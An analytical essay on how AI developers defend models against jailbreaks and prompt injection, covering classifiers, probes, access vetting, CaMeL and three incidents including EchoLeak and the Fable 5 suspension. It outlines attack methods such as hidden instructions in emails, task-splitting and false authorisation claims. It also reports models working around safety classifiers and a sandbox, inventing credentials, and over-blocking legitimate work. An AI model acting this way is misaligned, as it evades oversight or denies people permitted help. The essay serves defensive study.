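The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants rephrased questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that scored points because of their length. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a problem. Unlike most of what this field calls jailbreaks, it could be fixed with an ordinary software patch.

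The second system, designed to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power. However, nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version, and tests with a fixed set of attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

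On a sample of red-teaming prompts, a model with no safety training gave a forbidden answer about 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The comparison is a bit unfair to safety training, because participants had disguised these requests to get past classifiers, and many no longer looked harmful.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with most of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker's chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can ask again when an answer lacks detail, so the true figure would be higher, but a filter that fails fairly often on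 single questions could still stop most attempts to get complete instructions.

### A cheaper successor

Further attacks exposed weaknesses in the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in a private code that a classifier could not interpret from the answer alone. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Because the two drops differed so much, the researchers worried that somebody might find a third attack that reduces performance even less.

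Their first repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It costs about 50% more to run than the older pair. To bring the cost down, they added a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway while it writes:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score. The pair works better than two ordinary classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier make different mistakes.

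| System | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

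A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that draws answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

The most convincing result is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The evidence for better robustness is weaker. Testers sent the newest system in the table fewer queries than the oldest, and the counts are so small that, if the two were equally vulnerable, the newest would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the probe.

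Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Bounty participants didn't find one for the version with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone might find one for the final system too.

The probe is also relevant to the view that jailbreaks are an alignment problem, because it can often detect a harmful exchange from the activations of the model that is answering. The information was therefore present inside the model but didn't lead it to refuse. This doesn't prove that the model "knew" the request was harmful in any fuller sense, since a trained probe can pick up patterns that play no part in the model's behaviour.

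### Why a good filter blocks so many harmless requests

Suppose a model receives a million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then stops 990 harmful requests, misses 10, and also stops 9,990 harmless ones. If $r$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the harmful share of everything it blocks is

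$$\frac{rc}{rc+(1-r)f}$$

which comes to about 9%. Roughly ten out of every eleven blocked users did nothing wrong, even though the filter sounds excellent on paper.

Now suppose the company makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99.9% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones. It now blocks nine more harmful requests, but also 39,960 more harmless ones. That might be reasonable if the filter screens for requests about nerve agents, but it would be absurd if the filter screens for rude jokes.

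The example also helps with reading published refusal rates. A system that refuses 0.05% of all queries blocks 500 in a million. If 1,000 of that million were harmful, it would miss at least half. Either requests about weapons are much rarer than one in a thousand, which seems likely, or the filter lets many through. We can't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

### The safety margin and the four categories

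Anthropic made the cautious choice for Fable 5 by giving it a wider safety margin of blocked but probably harmless requests than any earlier model had. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the company wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block, until it can limit access to known good users |
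| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware to see how it works | Allow |

The categories cover some legitimate work as well as attacks. The company acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things on the prohibited list, and that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack mainly in who is doing it and what authorisation they have. A classifier's only input is the conversation, so it can't verify identity or authorisation.

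A jailbreak that gets only as far as the safety margin usually unblocks something in the low-risk row, well short of ransomware. The margin mainly gets in the way of people doing ordinary work. At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without triggering the filters' switch to a weaker model, according to company figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The remainder, up to one session in twenty, is a far higher rate than 0.05% of queries, although a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects.

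Switching to a weaker model is gentler than refusing. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets an answer, though from an older model. If the filter has correctly flagged an attacker, the attacker gets no more help than the older model would have given anyway.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all questions when it launched Fable 5, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, created new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional drug researchers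 still couldn't use the model for much of their work.

Since Fable 5.1, the company's cybersecurity limits have let anyone ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs. The company's reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This fits commercial software well but open-source software less well, because attackers can read that code too.

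### Watching accounts and banning users

A classifier usually judges one conversation at a time, but an attacker can split a task into pieces that are individually harmless. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with tasks that required a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw. Fable 5.1 alone never produced one. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and in 10 of them the testers had divided the task into requests that the rules allow, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, without revealing the overall goal to Fable 5.1. In four cases the testers obtained a working exploit, but each time a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

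Better filters wouldn't stop this unless they also blocked ordinary programming questions. Staff who can review an account's whole history are more likely to see what the pieces add up to, but not if the attacker spreads the pieces over several accounts or uses another company's model for the incriminating part, as the testers did.

Bans also limit the number of attempts. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the vendor closes an account after 20 failures. The attacker then has about an 18% chance of success before losing the account, and needs between five and six accounts on average to succeed. Opening that many accounts is a nuisance if each requires only an email address, but a passport check may put most people off.

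However, bans based only on the number of blocked requests would catch harmless users. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, a programmer who sends a thousand of them should expect about ten blocks. A security professional, whose work falls mostly inside the safety margin, would accumulate blocks much faster. Someone has to check what the requests contained, which takes staff time and means reading or automatically analysing customers' conversations.

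Monitoring after the fact also comes too late to withhold an answer. It works better against attacks that take weeks, such as a long campaign against a company's network, than against a request for a single dangerous recipe.

### Checking who is asking

If the same request is proper from one person and dangerous from another, the company can try to find out who is asking. Anthropic takes this approach with its most capable models. Anyone can use Fable, and according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes.

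A user's claim to be authorised has to be checked outside the conversation. The system card for Mythos 5.1 notes that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, so it may believe a user who merely claims to be a hospital's security officer. Such checks are slow, though. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and suspended access for everyone.

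Vetting reduces honest researchers' need to jailbreak a model, but it does the same for the occasional dishonest one who gets through. Thieves can also steal a vetted user's password. Offering a narrow product instead of open access can reduce that danger. For example, Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a business's code for flaws and suggest patches for a person to review. The customer gets much of the defensive benefit but has fewer opportunities to steer the model towards other tasks.

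With tiered access, the developer lets the model answer dangerous questions but tries to control who can ask them. Treating jailbreaks as an alignment problem helps little here, because the developer doesn't want the model to refuse vetted users.

### Blocking a new technique quickly

A company can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. Staff can generate many variations of one reported jailbreak and add them to the training data. Anthropic made this kind of repair after Amazon's finding in June, and the new classifier appeared within weeks.

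A developer can respond quickly to a jailbreak only if it hears about it quickly. Anthropic has said it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak already being used to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, which is a very high bar for an emergency response. For anything less severe, it hasn't promised a particular speed.

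Quick blocks tend to catch more harmless requests, as the June classifier did, and refining them is slow. Carefully rewriting the biology rules took several weeks. If a company responds to every report by blocking a little more, the safety margin grows each time and shrinks only if someone has time to refine the boundary.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Filters are meant to recognise bad text. For prompt injection, David C preferred to limit what the system can do once bad text gets through. The best-known design of that kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

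Imagine a user who asks an assistant to find the meeting time in Dana's latest email and add it to the calendar. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract a time, create a calendar entry.
2. A second language model reads the email. It has no access to any tools, and can only fill in the blank that the program left for it.
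3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before every action, that software checks the record against fixed rules. One rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came out of a stranger's email.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the first model never reads the email and the second can't send anything. This design comes closer than any amount of training to the separation of commands from data that programmers use against SQL injection, although it doesn't make either model harder to fool.

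On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools such as email and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. Some users will find it more inconvenient than they would expect from the seven-point gap, because it struggles whenever the next step depends on untrusted text. For example, "Do whatever Dana's email asks" is a normal request to a human assistant, but CaMeL can't plan for it without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules. If they are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for permission, and people who are asked too often stop reading the requests.

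The guarantee also doesn't cover every injection. Under CaMeL, the second model reads the job applicant's CV and fills in a blank marked "suitable or not". The instruction hidden in the CV can still cause it to write "suitable". The recruiter then gets a bad answer, even though the system has taken no forbidden action and the data has gone exactly where the program was written to send it.

CaMeL offers even less protection against a jailbreak when the harm is in the text itself. It trusts the user, so the hostile prompt goes straight to the model that writes the plan. If the user asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, the plan has one step, which is to write an answer and show it to the user. This satisfies every rule about where data may go. A rule against it would have to depend on what the answer means, so enforcing it would again require a classifier.

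Permissions help when a jailbroken agent acts on something its user doesn't control. If a customer talks a shop's support agent into issuing refunds, a fixed limit on refunds caps the loss, whatever the customer wrote. Permissions help less when the agent writes malicious code, because a user who can't run the code inside the vendor's system can copy it and run it elsewhere.

### Where the measures came from and who uses them

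Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team developed Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, as part of the company's commitments under its scaling policy. The researchers borrowed the bug bounty from security and called successful attacks on the later systems vulnerabilities. The probes, by contrast, grew out of research into what models represent internally, and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published an early comparison of them as filters that need little computation. The best method added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%, though the researchers who compared them warned that nobody had yet tested the method against attackers who adapt.

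A technique from alignment research therefore became the first stage of a filter against misuse. Anthropic now uses the combination of probe and classifier against cyberattacks as well as weapons. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a similar system for biology, but its first stage detects the topic rather than signs of a jailbreak.

Online services used account bans and identity checks against fraud long before language models existed. AI companies mostly classify them as safeguards. Limits on permissions come most clearly from security, where giving each program only the access it needs is a standard rule. Yet OpenAI tightened permissions in its own research systems this August because a model had reached external systems without any attacker involved, which is closer to an alignment problem.

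Limits around a model are useful because they don't depend on its good behaviour, but a model that is very good at finding flaws in software may find them in the limits too. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. As far as the company could tell, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

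## Three incidents followed from report to fix

Companies rarely publish what they did about a particular jailbreak or prompt injection, but three incidents have enough public information to follow from discovery to repair: a data leak in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a spying campaign that used Claude, and the bypass that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Microsoft treated the leak as a software vulnerability, and Anthropic treated the spying as misuse. People disagreed about whether the Fable 5 bypass was a jailbreak at all.

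### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal some of this material by emailing the employee instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, it could put confidential data into its answer in a form that the employee's software would send to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

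Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft's Security Response Center. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the complete one to May, about four months after the report, though it refers to "emergency patches". Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June, after an embargo of about five months, well over the customary 90 days. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt anyone, since Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

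Microsoft also wrote the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue. It reserved a number on 9 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and described the flaw as "AI command injection", which belongs to the same broad class as SQL injection. Aim Labs had called it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation had led the model to leak data from inside it. Both terms come from security, and there is no sign that anyone questioned whether the security team should handle the report.

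People who agreed on the label still disagreed on severity. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, which is Critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is High. CVSS adds a score for impact to a score for ease of exploitation, and multiplies the total by 1.08 if the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. The two calculations were

$$1.08 \times (4.7+3.9) \approx 9.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3.6+3.9 = 7.5$$

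Both bodies thought the flaw was easy to exploit and exposed a lot of confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread to other components and that an attacker could tamper with some information, presumably because the email changed what Copilot wrote. Without the tampering judgement, Microsoft's score would have been 8.6, which is only High.

In November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, EPSS still estimated about a 7% chance that attackers would exploit it within 30 days, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. Such an estimate makes little sense for a hosted service that its owner has already repaired, though it is useful for software that customers patch themselves, because many of them are slow to do it.

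EchoLeak got past a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes links to outside sites, and browser rules about where images may come from. Microsoft's reported changes include stripping certain links and images from incoming messages and letting customers keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. These measures make it harder to get data out, but the model may be as likely as before to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

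A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) said it regards indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of language models. It therefore tries to design products so that even a successful injection doesn't harm customers, and compares this to older techniques that keep attackers from exploiting memory errors in ordinary software. The company also said it looks for variants of each reported flaw.

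Researchers at the security company Varonis nevertheless found two more leaks. They reported one, called Reprompt, in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The other, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026 and affected Copilot's search tool for businesses. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the victim had to click once on a genuine Microsoft link. As in EchoLeak, the stolen data then left through a Microsoft service that Copilot's browser rules trusted, though it was a different service. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical even though its CVSS score was 6.5 and the company's 2024 classification reserved the critical rating for flaws that needed no click. It says there is no evidence that attackers used this flaw either.

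Willison (2025) had already seen leaks of this kind in a dozen products. They can occur whenever an assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. OpenAI fixed a similar leak in ChatGPT's research tool about two months after receiving the report, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and five to fix Reprompt. All of these were injections that leaked a user's data, so we can't tell from the security label alone how quickly a company will act.

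### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, a team in Anthropic's Safeguards organisation that investigates misuse, Threat Intelligence, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The team concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

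Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The attackers told it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and split the work into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people made a few important decisions, such as which stolen data to take. It also invented some results, including credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

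Anthropic's shorter summary, published under the same title, says the attackers tricked Claude by "jailbreaking it". The full report describes the deception as role-play and "social engineering", a security term for tricking people. The wording made no visible difference to who handled the case. Threat Intelligence investigated because somebody was attacking real organisations, and it would presumably have investigated even if Claude had cooperated without being tricked.

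Anthropic published no severity score. Staff spent ten days working out how far the campaign had gone, banning accounts as they found them. They notified authorities, industry partners and, where they thought it appropriate, the organisations affected, and Anthropic told the public on 13 November. The full report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders search their own records for the same attackers. Anthropic may have shared these privately. But outsiders have to take its word for most of the story, including who was responsible, and the company had some interest in appearing vigilant and its product capable. (It also had to admit that its safeguards had failed for a while.)

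After the bans, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It doesn't mention retraining Claude to recognise such stories as false. An alignment researcher would want to know why the model believed the attackers and whether it could have noticed what the small tasks added up to. Mythos 5.1 readily accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation, which suggests that the weakness has persisted to some degree. But training a model to be more suspicious would also make it doubt real security testers, who give the same explanation truthfully.

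The group's sustained activity, which peaked at several requests a second, led to its detection. A slower group might have lasted longer. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 15 a week. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations, in seven areas of harm, that the company disrupted up to August 2026. Misuse therefore continued after the 2025 repairs, but it is unclear from these figures whether it became more common, because Anthropic had also become better at finding it.

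### A hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models

On 31 March 2026, someone who goes by Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum about getting past Claude's refusals. By 21 June, Trim was marketing a product based on it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the findings of Cato Networks, the security company that traced the two posts. The product scans a website for weaknesses using two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and one from another company, along with 14 conventional tools. Trim promised a finished report in under ten minutes.

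Trim said access to Claude had cost $4 from a reseller on the messaging service Telegram. Account bans do little to deter someone who can replace a banned account for $4. In the earlier example of an attack that works 1% of the time, the attacker needed between five and six accounts on average, which would cost about $22 at this price.

Much of this evidence is Trim's advertising, and sellers of hacking tools have reason to exaggerate. The conventional scanners may provide most of the product's capability. Trim also recommended other models for requests that Claude kept refusing, so even a perfect fix to Claude would have disabled only part of the product. Mascellino's article doesn't mention a response from Anthropic, so it is unclear who at the company handled the case or what they changed.

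### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found what they described as a way past Fable 5's extra safeguards.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as a finder would in coordinated disclosure. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. This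 account comes from two people familiar with Amazon.

The account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) sounds more deliberate. Amazon called officials that Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies also contacted the administration. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story, also names Jassy among several technology leaders who raised concerns. Amazon said publicly that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

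| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic finishes disabling both models for all customers |
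| 16 June | Talks in Washington have reached an impasse |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its customers' nationality, it shut the models off for everyone.

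Even people who favour export controls on advanced AI questioned this one. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it stopped Canadian and British employees from doing research. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thought the order's legal basis was very weak because it relied on powers that weren't designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet.

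### The government's case and Anthropic's

Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side described a sudden call with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Most of these sources are unnamed and had a stake in the dispute. No official has publicly denied that Anthropic told the government about the release beforehand, and a source close to the company says the government did not object.

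One person familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access rather than dismissing the finding as isolated. CyberScoop reports the government's argument that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. By this reasoning, the same bypass is more dangerous on Fable 5 than on a weaker model because it gives access to greater capabilities.

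Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had seen the technique identify a few minor, known vulnerabilities. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials by phone that the bypass was not a full jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, every leading developer would have to stop releasing them.

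That prediction follows only if governments apply the standard to every model. The official who spoke to Axios was referring only to models at or above the level of Mythos. But officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody can bypass, and Anthropic was right that no developer could provide them.

The technical finding may not have been the main reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan describe several earlier disputes, including one with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The government had also approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The same bypass in another company's model might have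 led only to a phone call.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She describes the paper's tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but made repairs when asked. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

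In her view, this was ordinary defensive work and did not bypass the guardrails. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it and should then check the repair, so a model that couldn't help with these steps would be little use to them. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which Moussouris said Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and other experts couldn't check her reading of the paper because it was unpublished.

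Moussouris is right that the task was defensive, but the model still refused one wording of it and accepted another. An attacker could also ask for repairs, and the answer would show where the flaws were. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic intended Fable 5 to refuse. The company called it a borderline case, within the safety margin.

Anthropic then tested whether the result required an unusually capable model. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

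This is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also expose capabilities that only Mythos 5 has. Testing for that would mean using the technique on difficult code, with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test. The government hasn't published evidence that the technique did expose any.

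### The repair and its costs

The new classifier, which Anthropic trained with the government's help, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that, by Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked attacker might get much the same help from the replacement on the report's examples. The repair reduces the danger only if the technique also worked on problems that Opus 4.8 can't solve, and Anthropic said the evidence did not show this. The new classifier protects very little if Anthropic was right about severity, but it may protect a lot if the government was. Trim's advertised product also ran on Opus 4.8,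 so taking Fable 5 offline would not have stopped it.

Anthropic gives a figure for the new classifier's benefit but doesn't say how many more harmless requests it flags during routine coding and debugging. Without that second figure, outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth it. If a programmer makes 200 harmless requests a week and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them, that is one more interruption every five weeks, which most people would tolerate. If it wrongly blocks an extra 2%, that is four more interruptions every week.

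Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defensive work. The first prediction was too strong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but the second proved correct. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that the classifier sends ordinary defensive work to a weaker model. Most organisations can't avoid this by applying for special access, because they will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar treatment. That could be the most damaging consequence, though her post includes no example of a company doing so.

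The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But Anthropic reported the assessment without success rates or a description of the attacks. If the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why an emergency order was needed, unless officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

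### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He evidently meant something quite different from what alignment researchers mean by the word. None of Anthropic's announced changes involved retraining the underlying model.

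The company made four commitments:

- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around those models.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
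- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard.

Early access might help, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release. Those tests found no universal jailbreak, and the narrow finding came from somebody else two days after launch. More testers would find more bypasses before a release, but some would always remain.

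Prompt notification addresses the complaint about seriousness more directly. Officials might have responded differently if Anthropic had told them about Amazon's finding itself and included its own assessment. Anthropic also promised to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, set up under an executive order of 2 June. So the dispute brought Anthropic's safeguards work closer to the government's security system, even though the company still described the finding as a minor jailbreak.

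None of the commitments settles how severe a jailbreak must be before the government can take a model off the market. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which grew out of the dispute, could give both sides a common vocabulary, but officials don't have to follow it. In June Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The company's later promises are voluntary, and it still wanted regulation of all the leading developers.

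### Comparing the three cases

| | EchoLeak | Espionage campaign | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Aim Labs | Anthropic | Amazon |
| What people called it | A vulnerability | Misuse, with a jailbreak as the method | A jailbreak, a narrow jailbreak or ordinary defensive work |
| Who handled it | Microsoft's security staff | Anthropic's threat-intelligence staff | Anthropic and several government departments |
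| Severity | CVSS 9.3 or 7.5 | No published score | No agreed measure |
| Known victims of an attack | None | A handful of organisations | None |
| Who heard before the public | Microsoft | Authorities, partners and some of the targets | Anthropic, then the government |
| Main response | Closed the route for the data | Banned accounts and improved classifiers | Added a classifier |
| Time to that response | About four months | Bans within ten days | Under three weeks |
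| What remained | Similar leaks in Copilot | A model that people can mislead about their purpose | An unchanged model and more blocked harmless requests |

EchoLeak had the clearest security label of the three cases and took the longest to fix. That counts against the simple claim that calling something a vulnerability gets it fixed sooner, but it doesn't show that the label slowed Microsoft down. EchoLeak had no known victims, and fixing it required changes to a complicated product. The espionage case was more urgent because attackers were inside real networks, and it was quicker to act on because an administrator can ban an account in minutes. Anthropic had an equally obvious reason to hurry over Fable 5, because it couldn't sell the model until the government was satisfied.

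In the Fable 5 case, officials who called the finding a threat had the power to restrict the model, whereas Moussouris, who called the same finding normal defensive work, could only publish her objections. If she had been commerce secretary, the models would probably have stayed online, but her view of the danger and her authority would have mattered as much as her choice of words. The label may have made the government's position easier to explain, because "jailbreak" sounds alarming to people who don't know that some jailbreaks produce nothing useful.

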